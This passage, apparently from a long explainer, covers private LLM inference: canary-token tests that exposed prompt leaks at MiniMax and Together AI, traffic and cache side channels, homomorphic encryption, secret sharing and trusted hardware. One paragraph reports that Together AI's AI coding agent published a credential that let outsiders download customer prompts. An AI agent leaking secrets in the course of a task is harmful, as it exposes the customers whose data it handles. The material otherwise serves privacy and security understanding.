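OpenRouter is adapting the researchers' method for continuous use and is checking network routes for signs that providers forward requests to others. It will require "appropriate assurances and validation" before it restores an endpoint's ZDR status. Previously, it labelled endpoints as ZDR without running such tests itself, so its labels were little better evidence than the providers' promises.

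### Explanations from the providers

On 26 November, Reuters reported that the Chinese lab was MiniMax, as relayed by Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026) and other outlets. Two days earlier, MiniMax had published its own explanation, saying that its security monitoring software had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs, and automatically opened some of them. These included links from ZDR requests. MiniMax said it had turned the software off on the routes it had confirmed, deleted the stored links, and found no sign in the requests it checked that anyone had disclosed prompts or answers to third parties.

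Even by this account, MiniMax stored part of the content of queries that customers had asked it not to store. A link can itself be sensitive, since many private documents are open to anyone who has the address.

The explanation fits much of what Dragos saw. But the Korean journalist 송 (2026) reports in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* that the links were opened 40 to 130 hours after the researchers sent them. That is slow for a check meant to catch dangerous links, although software that scans logs in batches might take that long.

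Two other observations are harder to explain. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. After the automatic link-opening stopped on 22 October, someone also tried to download private code repositories mentioned only in prompts to MiniMax's models. According to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), MiniMax did not comment on either observation.

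Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the Feishu link. The Hacker News concludes that whoever posted the link was reading a saved copy of the full prompt. A stored list of links, like the one in MiniMax's security logs, would also have contained the full link, so the post does not prove that anyone kept the rest of the prompt. It does suggest that people, not only security software, had access to what was stored. Deleting the logs protected customers from further leaks, but may also have removed evidence that an outside investigator could have used to determine whether the full prompt was kept.

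Atlas Cloud, an American company that resold MiniMax's models, stopped sending requests to MiniMax and told users of three of the models to treat any secret they had sent as exposed. Users can replace exposed passwords, but not information such as a hospital patient's diagnosis.

Together AI's *Security event* (2026) concerns a leak of some of the prompts that customers sent to its service in June and July. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, explains that the company had sampled requests to three models to use in software testing and stored the samples in a private online repository. An AI coding agent then put a credential for that repository into the company's public code. An unauthorised party used the credential to download the samples, which included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

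Together AI said it was authorised to collect the samples. The company had copied the prompts to a place with weaker protection, so nobody had to break into the servers that ran the models. OpenRouter's announcement also links to notices from Novita, about requests to MiniMax's models, and from Phala, which sells access to models on protected hardware.

### What a canary token can show

If someone uses a long random key that appeared only in one prompt, a person or program must have extracted it from that prompt, because nobody could plausibly guess it. This test works without the provider's cooperation and can reveal a breach that the provider has missed.

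The test is less good at showing who was responsible for a leak. A query may pass through a gateway and a reseller before it reaches the model, and a leak at any of these points would look the same to the tester. The key that passed through an undisclosed routing service shows how easily a tester could blame the wrong company. A tester can narrow the search by sending different tokens along different routes.

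Use of a token also doesn't always show wrongdoing, because a model with web search may need to open the links in a prompt. One large American provider kept visiting a link for more than two months after Dragos sent it in a single search request. These visits show that the provider kept the link, but not that an employee read the prompt or that the provider had promised to delete it.

Silence is much weaker evidence. Suppose a tester sends N tokens, an eavesdropper reads a share r of the prompts, and uses each secret it reads with probability u. If these events are independent, the chance that the tester sees nothing is

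(1 − ru)^N.

If the eavesdropper reads one prompt in 100 and tries one secret in ten, then ru is 0.001, and a tester who sends 1,000 tokens has about a 37% chance of seeing none of them used. If none of 10,000 tokens were used, the tester could be fairly confident that ru was below about 0.0003. That does not bound r, the number the hospital cares about. An eavesdropper who wants medical records and never tries passwords has u = 0, and so can read every prompt without setting off a token.

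Real leaks are also less regular than the formula assumes. A thief may copy traffic for only a few hours, and may not use a stolen secret until weeks later, as happened with the Feishu link. A hospital could plant fake patients with unique contact details in its queries, which would tempt a thief interested in medical data more than an AWS key would. Even if nobody contacted the fake patients, someone could still have read the real records.

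### What encrypted traffic reveals

An observer who can't decrypt the connection may still learn something about a query. Most chatbots stream their answers, sending each piece as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words, but the size and timing of the packets vary with the text.

In 2024, Weiss and colleagues showed in *What Was Your Prompt?* that packet sizes could reveal the lengths of individual tokens. They used a language model to guess text that fitted those lengths, and accurately reconstructed 29% of the answers in their tests and inferred the topic of 55%. Several providers then began to pad their packets or send tokens in groups.

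Microsoft's McDonald and Bar Or followed this in November 2025 with *Whisper Leak*, which needs only the overall pattern of packet sizes and times. They recorded encrypted answers to many versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and to thousands of unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to recognise the sensitive topic and tested them on 28 models.

For many of the models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic) with recall (the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags). This score is not the share of conversations classified correctly. A surveillance system would face a harder task because sensitive topics are rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is about the topic, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the others raises about 100 false alarms for each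 conversation on the topic. At roughly this ratio, the researchers estimated that, for many models, an observer could still find 5% to 20% of the conversations on the topic with 100% precision.

An internet provider or a government that monitors a network could therefore identify some people who discuss a chosen subject without reading their conversations. The main experiment used a single topic, so it does not show how well an observer could distinguish questions about HIV, for example, from other medical questions. The general topic would also reveal less about a hospital that always used the same diagnostic model than about a member of the public, because observers would already expect the hospital's queries to be medical.

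OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random text of varying length to the streamed messages, and Mistral made a similar change. Microsoft reported that the defence on Azure reduced the attack's success enough that it no longer considered the attack a practical risk. The researchers also tested sending several tokens together and inserting extra packets. Each defence reduced the leak, but none removed it. Users can avoid most of the leak by requesting the complete answer at once, though its total size and the time it takes may still reveal a little.

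### Shared caches

Prompt caching can also leak information about queries. When many prompts begin with the same text, a provider can store the model's intermediate results for that beginning and reuse them, so later prompts that start the same way get faster answers. If all customers share one cache, an unusually fast answer can reveal that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

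Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers for prompt caching in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). They compared response times for prompts that should have been in the cache with times for new ones, and tested whether the difference was larger than chance would explain. Eight providers showed signs of caching, and seven of these, including OpenAI, shared a cache between customers. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them about the findings.

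The leak lets an outsider confirm a guess about another customer's text but does not display the text. A long and detailed patient record is therefore hard to expose this way, though a standard form with only a name and a common diagnosis near the top would be easier to guess. The usual defence is to give each customer a separate cache, which means repeating some work. Doctors at the same hospital would still share one, so a hospital that restricts which staff may see a record may need to separate its departments' caches too.

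## Computing on queries the provider cannot read

Homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation let servers run a model on a query, such as a patient's record, without being able to read it, so the provider cannot leak it. Both take far more work than running the model in the usual way, and researchers have spent a decade reducing that overhead.

### One score, computed two ways

Suppose a diagnostic model has two weights, 2 and 3, and a patient's two measurements are 5 and 7. The model's score is the weighted sum 2 · 5 + 3 · 7 = 31. A neural network computes huge numbers of sums like this one.

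Under additively homomorphic encryption, anyone can combine two encrypted numbers into an encryption of their sum without the decryption key. Suppose a hospital sends the provider encryptions of 5 and 7, and the provider's model multiplies them by weights of 2 and 3. By repeated addition, the provider can compute an encryption of 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 = 31, which only the hospital can decrypt.

In a toy scheme, all numbers wrap around at 10,000, and the hospital's secret key is s = 321. To encrypt a message m, the hospital picks a random number a and a small random error e, and computes b = a · s + 100m + e. The encrypted message, or ciphertext, is the pair (a, b).

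1. The hospital encrypts 5 with a = 17 and e = 2. Then b = 5,457 + 500 + 2 = 5,959, and the ciphertext is (17, 5,959).
2. It encrypts 7 with a = 40 and e = 1. Then b = 12,840 + 700 + 1 = 13,541, which wraps around to 3,541, and the ciphertext is (40, 3,541).
3. The provider multiplies the ciphertexts by its weights and adds them: 2 · (17, 5,959) + 3 · (40, 3,541) = (154, 22,541), which wraps around to (154, 2,541).
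4. The hospital computes 2,541 − 154 · 321 = −46,893, which is the same as 3,107 after wrapping around. It divides by 100, rounds, and gets 31.

An attacker could break this toy by trying all 10,000 keys, so real schemes use keys made of many secret numbers.

Secure multi-party computation can produce the same score by splitting the query into pieces, called secret shares, and sending them to two servers. This time the numbers wrap around at 101. The hospital picks 60 and 20 at random and sends them to server A. It sends 46 and 88 to server B, because 60 + 46 = 106, which wraps around to 5, and 20 + 88 = 108, which wraps around to 7.

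- Server A computes 2 · 60 + 3 · 20 = 180, which wraps around to 79.
- Server B computes 2 · 46 + 3 · 88 = 356, which wraps around to 53.

The hospital adds 79 and 53 to get 132, which wraps around to 31. Server A cannot infer anything about the patient from its 60. If the measurement had been 50 instead of 5, server A could have received the same 60 and server B would have received 91.

Arithmetic on shares takes little more computation than ordinary arithmetic, but the hospital has to trust the two servers not to collude. Homomorphic encryption needs only one server and no such trust, but its ciphertexts are large and slow to compute on.

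### Noise and levels

The small errors make full-sized schemes of this kind secure. Without them, anyone who could guess a few messages could find the key by solving a set of equations with school algebra. The errors turn this into a problem called learning with errors (LWE), which cryptographers believe is hard when the key is long enough.

The drawback is that the errors add up. The 3,107 in the example contains an error of 7, from 2 · 2 + 3 · 1. If the original errors had been 20 and 10, the hospital would have decrypted 3,170 and rounded it to 32 instead of 31.

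Noise grows much faster when the provider multiplies two encrypted numbers. Such multiplications are unavoidable in a language model, because its attention step multiplies numbers that both depend on the user's text.

*Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) reports that most encrypted machine learning today uses a scheme called CKKS. CKKS packs a list of decimal numbers into one ciphertext and treats the noise as a rounding error. The server can add two lists, multiply them entry by entry, or rotate a list to shift its entries along, and it has to build the model from these three operations.

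Each CKKS ciphertext has a limited number of levels, and every multiplication uses one up. When none are left, the server must refresh the ciphertext by a procedure called bootstrapping, which Craig Gentry invented in 2009. Bootstrapping works because decryption is itself a calculation, which the provider can run using an encrypted copy of the secret key supplied by the hospital. This produces a new ciphertext of the same message with room for more multiplications, without revealing the message or the key to the provider. Lim and colleagues describe this step as extremely computationally demanding, and it often takes more running time than any other step.

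A CKKS result still contains its noise after decryption, so a hospital that publishes raw scores with all their digits could expose its key. In the toy scheme, suppose the hospital shows the provider the unrounded 3,107. The provider then knows that 2,541 − 154 · s equals exactly 3,107. With no unknown error in the equation, the provider is much closer to finding s.

### Why non-linear layers cost so much

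Additions and multiplications are enough to compute the linear parts of a network but not activation functions such as ReLU. A provider can't see whether an encrypted number is negative, so it can't tell when to replace it with zero. It has to approximate ReLU with a polynomial and evaluate it on every number.

Computing higher powers uses up more levels, and each extra level brings the next bootstrapping closer. Computing x⁸ takes three multiplications in a row (x², x⁴, x⁸), and a polynomial of degree 31 needs about five levels.

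The polynomial must also be accurate over the whole range of numbers the model might produce. The exponential function, which attention uses, is close to 1 + x + x²/2 when x is small. Both are about 1.105 at x = 0.1, but at x = 5 the polynomial gives 18.5 and the true value is about 148. Language models occasionally produce very large intermediate values, and *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues) lists these among the main obstacles to running Llama models under CKKS. Large values make bootstrapping less precise and require higher-degree polynomials, which take more computation.

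Choosing the next token is another non-linear step. The server must either find the highest of tens of thousands of encrypted scores or send the scores to the user and wait for a reply before every token.

### From handwritten digits to Llama

CryptoNets, which Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues presented in 2016, was an early neural network that ran on homomorphically encrypted images. It recognised handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. The network squared numbers in place of functions that are difficult to compute on encrypted data, as SafetyNets did a year later, and it was shallow enough to need no bootstrapping. One run on an ordinary PC took 250 seconds whether it processed a single image or the maximum of 4,096, so the network could process up to about 59,000 images an hour.

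Graphics processors made it possible to run larger models on encrypted queries. The encrypted version of GPT-2 in *EncryptedLLM* (2025) ran more than 200 times faster on a graphics processor than on a CPU. Thor, another 2025 system, took about ten minutes to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a 110-million-weight model that analyzes text but does not generate it.

Park and colleagues then ran Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. Their system accepts up to 4,096 tokens of input but encrypts only the last 128. This would suit a hospital that sends the same long, public instructions with every query and needs to hide only a short note about the patient.

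On 30 November 2026 the Belgian company Belfort released Bel-0, which runs Llama 3.1 8B on encrypted text. De Poorter (2026) gives its speed as two tokens per second on eight NVIDIA B200 processors in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*. Belfort's technical pages list it as 1.7 tokens per second.

| System | Model | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoNets | Small digit-recognition network | One PC | 250 s for up to 4,096 images |
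| Thor | BERT-base, 110 million weights | One A100 processor | 602 s to read 128 tokens |
| Park and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Eight RTX 4090 processors | 33 s per token written |
| Bel-0 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Eight B200 processors | 0.6 s per token written |

Bel-0's advantage over the Llama 2 system comes partly from its much more powerful processors. The fastest academic system that *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* (Faisal, 2026) mentions is Sylph, which generates a token every 12 seconds.

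Bel-0's output also stays close to the original model's. Faisal reports that its next token differed from the unencrypted version's in 0.028% of cases, or about 85 of 304,061 tokens. By comparison, Sable's whole-number copy of Qwen2.5-32B differed from the original at nearly 14% of positions. The two tests used different models and texts, but the large gap suggests that encrypted computation changes a model's answers much less than converting the model for a proof does.

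### What Bel-0 can and cannot do

Bel-0 is about 70 times slower than the same model without encryption. A 100-token answer takes about a minute and would cost about 50 cents if each processor rented for four dollars an hour. Belfort estimates that if several users shared a processor, it could produce 2,800 tokens per dollar, so the same answer would cost less than four cents.

According to Belfort's *Current limitations*, a prompt to Bel-0 can have at most 128 tokens, and the prompt and answer together at most 513. A hospital could fit a short radiology note into 128 tokens, but not a patient's history. Bel-0 also serves only one request at a time and retains nothing between requests.

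The public demonstration does not keep queries secret. Belfort explains that all users of the preview share one secret key, and it has published the number from which it generated that key, so anyone who obtains a ciphertext from the preview can decrypt it. According to Faisal, Belfort's servers also store the key. De Poorter's announcement, however, says that only the user holds it. The company tells people to use only test data.

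Belfort chose a shared secret key for convenience, so that it has to store only one set of evaluation keys. The server needs these keys, which include the encrypted material for bootstrapping, to compute on a user's data, and each set takes up about 45 gigabytes. Some testers have run Bel-0 with their own keys, so the speed figures are still some evidence of how fast a private service would be. A hospital with its own key would have to upload its 45-gigabyte set once, which takes an hour at 100 megabits per second.

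Even with separate keys, the server would see when a request arrived, where it came from, and how large it was. Encrypted prompts add about half a megabyte of traffic. A 100-token answer, which Bel-0 sends one token at a time, brings the total to about 1.4 megabytes. An observer could probably work out the length of an answer from the amount of traffic, though not the lengths of its words. The hospital also has to trust the software on its own computers, which handles the prompt before encryption and holds the key. Encryption also doesn't stop the server from running a different model.

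It would be easier for a hospital to run this model, Llama 3.1 8B, in its own building, and the patient's record would never leave. Meta publishes the weights, which take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each and fit on one graphics processor. Encryption is worthwhile when the weights are secret or the model is too big for the user's machines. Belfort plans models with 27 and 70 billion weights, and hopes that its own hardware will make encrypted models cheaper than in-house ones by 2029.

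Many diagnostic models are far smaller than Llama. Google's HEIR compiler converts ordinary programs into ones that run on encrypted data, and it can already handle several small pre-trained models (Kun, 2026, *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*). A provider using such a tool needs much less expertise in cryptography than building CryptoNets required.

### Structured lattices and the November results

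Every guarantee of homomorphic encryption depends on how hard the underlying problem is to solve. LWE is a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Recovering the key amounts to finding the grid point nearest to a given position.

In plain LWE, the provider has to store and process a large table of unrelated random numbers. Practical schemes use a structured version, Ring-LWE, which replaces a table of n² entries with a single polynomial that has n random coefficients, where n is called the ring's degree. This structure makes the keys much smaller and lets CKKS pack thousands of values into one ciphertext, but cryptographers have long worried that an attacker might find a way to exploit it.

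An internal Anthropic model has now done so, at least on paper. On 30 November 2026, the day of Bel-0's release, Anthropic published an algorithm that would let a quantum computer solve some structured lattice problems much faster than cryptographers had thought possible for very large n. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), some of whose members had received the results two weeks earlier, responded the same day. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, leaving out less important factors, as

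n^(poly(k) · log n),

where k is the rank, the number of polynomials that make up the secret, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k.

If k is fixed and poly(k) is taken as 1, this is 2 to the power (log₂ n)². Raising n from 256 to 65,536 then quadruples the exponent, from 64 to 256. Against earlier attacks, the same increase in n would have multiplied the exponent by roughly 256, other things being equal.

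These figures describe only how the required computation grows, and they leave out enormous factors. CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards based on structured lattices, would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks on these standards need much less computation and are already infeasible. CIRG therefore recommends that organisations continue to adopt the standards, although it expects somebody to improve the newer attack soon.

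CIRG's estimates do not cover homomorphic encryption, which differs from the standards in ways that may matter. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the degree n at 256 and raise the rank k for more security. CKKS, a homomorphic encryption scheme, usually keeps k at 1 and raises n, often to 32,768 or 65,536, to make room for noise and long lists of values. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, argues that the attack needs degrees far above the 256 to 1,024 that standardised schemes use.

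The attack's speed-up grows with n, but a large rank k slows the attack down. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an update in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says that the attack's running time is exponential in a polynomial of the rank, so its effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that part. CKKS would get little protection from this slowdown. The results therefore seem likely to weaken the long-term case for homomorphic encryption more than the case for ML-KEM, though this is an inference from the formula, not a demonstrated attack. An estimate for real CKKS settings would also need to account for the size of the numbers and errors, which Ryan says strongly affect whether an attack succeeds.

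In *Now It Can Be Told*, written before the paper came out, Aaronson (2026) expects cryptographers to fall back on unstructured lattices, which need larger keys. Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on these lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them. Larger keys would be a nuisance for ML-KEM's users but a much bigger problem for homomorphic encryption. Homomorphic schemes based on plain LWE exist, but a server that already stores 45 gigabytes per user can't easily replace each polynomial with a table thousands of times larger.

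CIRG also mentions recent attacks that run on ordinary computers and target structured lattices. They build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain problems are. The attacks are only slightly faster than exponential, and CIRG doesn't estimate how much computation they would take in practice.

### Records that must stay secret for decades

An attacker can store a ciphertext today and decrypt it when quantum computers arrive. Ryan gives this as the reason companies have adopted new encryption schemes sooner than new signature schemes, since a future computer can't forge a signature in time to fool anyone now.

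Medical records are especially exposed because they can stay sensitive for decades. A genetic test on a child born this year may still matter to that person, and to their own children, in 2090, long after a credit card number would have expired.

With homomorphic encryption, the provider receives the full encrypted query, so it could build an archive without intercepting any traffic. Moving to a stronger scheme in 2035 would not protect the queries the hospital had already sent. The hospital also cannot easily use the hybrids that CIRG recommends for ordinary encryption, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker must break both. The provider would have to remove the extra layer before computing on the data.

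A hospital could remove names, dates and other identifying details from a record before encrypting it. Anyone who decrypted the query decades later would then find a diagnosis with no obvious link to a patient. This works less well for genetic data, which can identify a person by itself.

Secret sharing avoids part of this problem because a single random share contains no information for any computer to extract. But the shares still travel over ordinary encrypted connections, and an eavesdropper who recorded both could later break the encryption and combine them. This risk has become more pressing since 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The companies withheld the details but said that the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do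 not affect the new post-quantum standards. Connections that use ML-KEM should therefore be safer for sending shares than older ones.

### Multiplying two shared values

In the earlier example, both servers knew the weights. If the weights are secret too, the model's owner can split them into shares in the same way, but then the servers have to multiply one shared number by another. It isn't enough for each server to multiply its own shares, because the product also depends on A's shares multiplied by B's.

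Donald Beaver found a standard solution in 1991. Before the query arrives, the servers receive shares of two random numbers and of their product. Suppose these are 17, 30 and 17 · 30 = 510, which becomes 5 because the numbers wrap around at 101. The servers now have to multiply the measurement, 5, by the weight, 2.

| Value | Server A's share | Server B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement, 5 | 60 | 46 |
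| Weight, 2 | 90 | 13 |
| Random number, 17 | 40 | 78 |
| Random number, 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Their product, 5 | 70 | 36 |

1. Each server subtracts its share of 17 from its share of the measurement. They exchange the results and learn the difference, 5 − 17 = −12.
2. They do the same with 30 and the weight, and learn 2 − 30 = −28.
3. Server A computes 70 − 12 · 11 − 28 · 40 + (−12)(−28) = −846, which wraps around to 63.
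4. Server B computes 36 − 12 · 19 − 28 · 78 = −2,376, which wraps around to 48.

The new shares add up to 111, which wraps around to 10, the correct product. The servers have seen −12 and −28, but they learn nothing from these differences because 17 and 30 were random and neither server knew them. Every multiplication needs a fresh set of random numbers. A trusted outsider can supply them, or the two servers can produce them together with other cryptographic tools, which takes longer.

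### Garbled circuits

Shares also hide a number's sign. Server A can't determine from its 60 whether the shared number is positive, so the servers need another method for ReLU. The classic one is the garbled circuit, which Andrew Yao devised in the 1980s.

The servers first write the function as a circuit of logic gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs one. Server A generates two random labels for every wire, one meaning 0 and the other meaning 1. For an AND gate, it makes a table with four rows, one for each pair of input bits. Each row contains the label for the correct output, encrypted with the two input labels for that row. A then shuffles the rows and sends them to server B.

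Server B receives one label for each input wire. It can decrypt only one row of each table, which gives it one label for the next gate, and so on to the end of the circuit. It never learns which bits the labels represent. B gets the labels for the bits of its own share through oblivious transfer, a protocol that lets it collect the right label without A learning which one it took. The circuit outputs fresh shares of the result, and the servers return to ordinary arithmetic on shares.

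With a common method, the table for each AND gate takes 32 bytes. If one ReLU needs 100 such gates, a network with a million ReLUs requires sending 3.2 gigabytes of tables for a single image.

Distance also adds to the delay. The servers can exchange the numbers for thousands of multiplications in one message, but each layer has to wait for the one before it. If a prediction takes 1,000 exchanges and each takes 50 milliseconds between distant data centres, the servers spend 50 seconds waiting. In the same building, where an exchange might take 0.3 milliseconds, they wait 0.3 seconds.

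### Servers that might collude

Secret sharing protects the patient only while the two servers don't show each other their shares. If A sends B its 60, B can add its own 46 and learn the measurement. No one could tell from the answer that this had happened.

The hospital should therefore look closely at who runs the servers. Two companies are not very independent if they rent machines from the same cloud provider or answer to the same court. A merger could also bring both sets of stored shares under one owner years later.

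The safest arrangement is for the hospital to be one of the two parties. It keeps its share on its own machine, and the model's owner runs the other machine. Neither has to trust an outsider, but the hospital must do its part of the computation for every query.

Some systems add a third party that helps with the calculation and must not collude with either of the others. This makes the calculation faster, but Soin, Bhatu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing*, object that it weakens security and might add legal work.

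### The chest X-ray study

Soin and colleagues tested the two-party arrangement on real medical images. One machine represented the vendor and held the weights, and the other represented the hospital and held the X-rays. Each had four processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory, and a fast connection linked them. They used CrypTFlow2, which converts an ordinary neural network into a two-party protocol and replaces garbled circuits with a more efficient way to compare shared numbers.

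The model was DenseNet-121, an image network with 121 layers and 7 million weights. It looks for 14 findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. The researchers ran it with and without encryption on 1,149 images, 668 from a US test set and 481 from six hospitals and imaging centres in India. Panels of radiologists had supplied the correct answers.

They measured accuracy by AUROC (another name for AUC), here the chance that a patient with a condition scores higher than one without it. The average was 0.89 on the US images and 0.90 on the Indian ones, both with and without encryption. The largest difference for a single condition was for an enlarged heart on the US images, where the AUROC was 0.90 with encryption and 0.88 without, well within the margin of error.

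The researchers also found no significant difference in the distribution of the model's scores. The test they used can miss small changes, but on the Indian images the two distributions never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points, or about two images in 481. Encryption evidently had almost no effect on the model's accuracy.

Keeping the X-rays private increased the processing time per image from 0.3 seconds to 15 minutes. The two machines exchanged 60 gigabytes of data to process each 0.3-megabyte X-ray. The whole test set would take one pair of machines about 12 days and 69 terabytes of communication. A hospital with a 100-megabit-per-second connection would need 80 minutes to transfer the data for one image.

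Soin and colleagues wanted hospitals to be able to test a vendor's model before buying it, which is less urgent than daily diagnosis. The usual legal agreements for sharing patient data can take weeks or months, so a 12-day test might still be faster, and a hospital could shorten it by running many images in parallel. The test hides the X-rays from the vendor and the model's weights from the hospital. It therefore avoids a problem with cryptographic proofs of a model's score, which would require the hospital to show its test cases to the provider.

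The study used carefully selected past images and did not test CT or MRI scans, which contain far more data. It also did not compare the cost of computing with the legal fees it might save.

### Language models between two or three servers

Language models are even harder, because they have thousands of times more weights than DenseNet-121 and must repeat the computation for every token. Lim and colleagues consider the amount of communication the main obstacle to scaling multi-party systems.

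In 2023, a three-server system called PUMA produced one token from LLaMA 7B in about five minutes. BumbleBee, a two-party system from 2025, uses homomorphic encryption for the large matrix products and secret shares for the non-linear steps. Its developers reported that it ran about three times as fast as BOLT, a two-party system from 2024, and sent a tenth as much data.

Bel-0 takes 0.6 seconds per token and PUMA takes five minutes, but PUMA is three years older and ran on ordinary processors. The two also suit different users. A hospital that queries Bel-0 exchanges about a megabyte per answer and can use a normal internet connection. With a two-party protocol, the hospital would need its own server, a very fast link to the provider, and preferably a machine in the same data centre.

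## Protected hardware that certifies what it runs

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor mode that shields running code and its memory from the machine's owner. A provider can use one to run a model at almost its usual speed on queries that its own staff can't read. The hardware also signs an attestation, a statement of which software it is running, so a TEE supports both integrity and confidentiality. But the hospital has to trust the chips' makers and depend on a good deal of software and configuration, which failed at several providers in 2026.

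### A session, step by step

Hosted models mostly use TEEs that protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a larger one. Intel calls its version TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. An older Intel system, SGX, protects individual programs. The details differ, but a typical session goes like this:

1. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip. Administrators who copy the memory get only ciphertext.
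2. As the virtual machine starts, the system takes a fingerprint of each piece of software before running it. The combined result is called the measurement.
3. A program inside the virtual machine generates a pair of keys. Anyone may use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which stays in the protected memory, can decrypt it.
4. The hospital's computer sends a fresh random number. The hardware signs a report that contains this number, the measurement, and a fingerprint of the public key.
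5. The hospital's computer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the measurement with the published value for the software it expects.
6. If everything matches, it encrypts the patient's record to the public key and sends it. The answer comes back encrypted too.

The random number stops a provider from resending an old report, as in Song's design for proofs. Without the key's fingerprint, the provider could show a genuine report and then supply its own key.

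The measurement has to reflect every component and the order in which they started. In a toy version, a register starts at 0. To record a component, the processor multiplies the register by 7, adds the component's fingerprint, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. If the firmware, operating system and model server have fingerprints 12, 30 and 45, the register goes from 0 to 12, then 13, then 35. If the provider alters the operating system, changing its fingerprint to 31, the register ends at 42 and the hospital's check fails. Software that starts later can add to the register but can't reset it.

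In the toy example, a cheat could avoid detection by choosing a model server with fingerprint 38, which brings the register back to 35. Real systems use a cryptographic fingerprint function, and nobody knows how to find a replacement server that would defeat it in this way.

The published fingerprint is useful only if somebody knows what the software it identifies does. Some providers publish their source code and arrange the build so that anyone who compiles it gets the same fingerprint. An auditor can then check the code for anything that stores queries.

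The user's software must also be trustworthy, because it does the checking. The company sol pbc makes a journal program that can send entries to a model on rented machines in Microsoft's cloud. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) explains that the expected values are built into the open-source program on the user's device, so the company can't change them without visibly releasing a new version to everyone. If any check fails, the program sends nothing.

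An attestation covers the software a machine started with. jer and extro acknowledge that it does not show what the software does afterwards, so their promise to keep no entries depends on how they built the software.

### Graphics processors and weights

Most of a language model's computation runs on graphics processors, which have their own memory. If only the main processor were protected, the patient's record would leave the protected zone as soon as the model began processing it.

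An appendix to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes how to extend hardware protection to the graphics processor. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations have a confidential mode in which the processor shields its memory and sets up an encrypted channel to the virtual machine. The main program still runs on the central processor, so the provider needs protection on both processors. The graphics processor also produces its own signed evidence, which the user's software should check. A large model spans several graphics processors, and the links between them need protection too.

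A program such as vLLM can serve almost any language model, so measuring the program alone doesn't show which model it loaded. A provider could run genuine, attested software with a smaller model's weights.

The appendix proposes measuring everything in a chain. The measurement covers the core of the operating system and a small start-up program, which checks the disk. The model server, whose code is public, then fingerprints the weights and confirms that each model name always goes with the same fingerprint. At two gigabytes a second, fingerprinting the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-weight model takes 70 seconds, and the server needs to do it only when it loads the model.

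As with a commitment, the hospital still has to tie this fingerprint to the model its doctors tested.

*Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that tests attestations from several providers every day, recorded one case of model substitution. On 5 May 2026, a client program asked NEAR AI, a company that hosts models in TEEs, for DeepSeek-V3.1, but the endpoint served Qwen3.5-122B without notifying the client. According to the registry, the client detected the swap because it had a rule that compared the model named in the evidence with the one requested. A client that checked only for genuine hardware could have missed it. The registry does not establish why the swap happened.

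An attestation, like a cryptographic proof, can cover a single answer. Phala's *Private Inference* advertises a signed receipt with every response, containing a fingerprint of the response and a link to the attested session. A hospital could file the receipt with the patient's record and show years later which software had produced a diagnosis.

### What the protection costs

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* measured the cost for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights on one H100 graphics processor.

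| Measure | Queries at once | With TEE | Without TEE | Cost of TEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before the first token | 1 | 71 ms | 65 ms | 9.23% longer |
| Delay before the first token | 64 | 79 ms | 68 ms | 16.18% longer |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 99 | 117 | 15.38% fewer |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 943 | 971 | 2.88% fewer |

The last row matters most to a busy provider, which sells tokens and serves many users at once. At that rate, it would need about 103 protected processors to do the work of 100 ordinary ones. The 16% increase in delay is 11 milliseconds, which a doctor would not notice.

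The 2.88% may be too low. An H100 can usually produce several thousand tokens a second with a model of this size, so something other than the processor may have limited both runs and hidden part of the overhead.

Later measurements still point to a modest overhead. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek and colleagues found that H100 graphics processors lost 4% to 8% of their throughput, and that the loss shrank with longer inputs and more simultaneous queries. They also ran Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion weights entirely on protected central processors, which lost less than 10% of their throughput. Much of the extra work on a graphics processor comes from encrypting the data that enters and leaves it. A larger model does more calculation for each piece of text it receives, so encryption should take up a smaller share of the total work.

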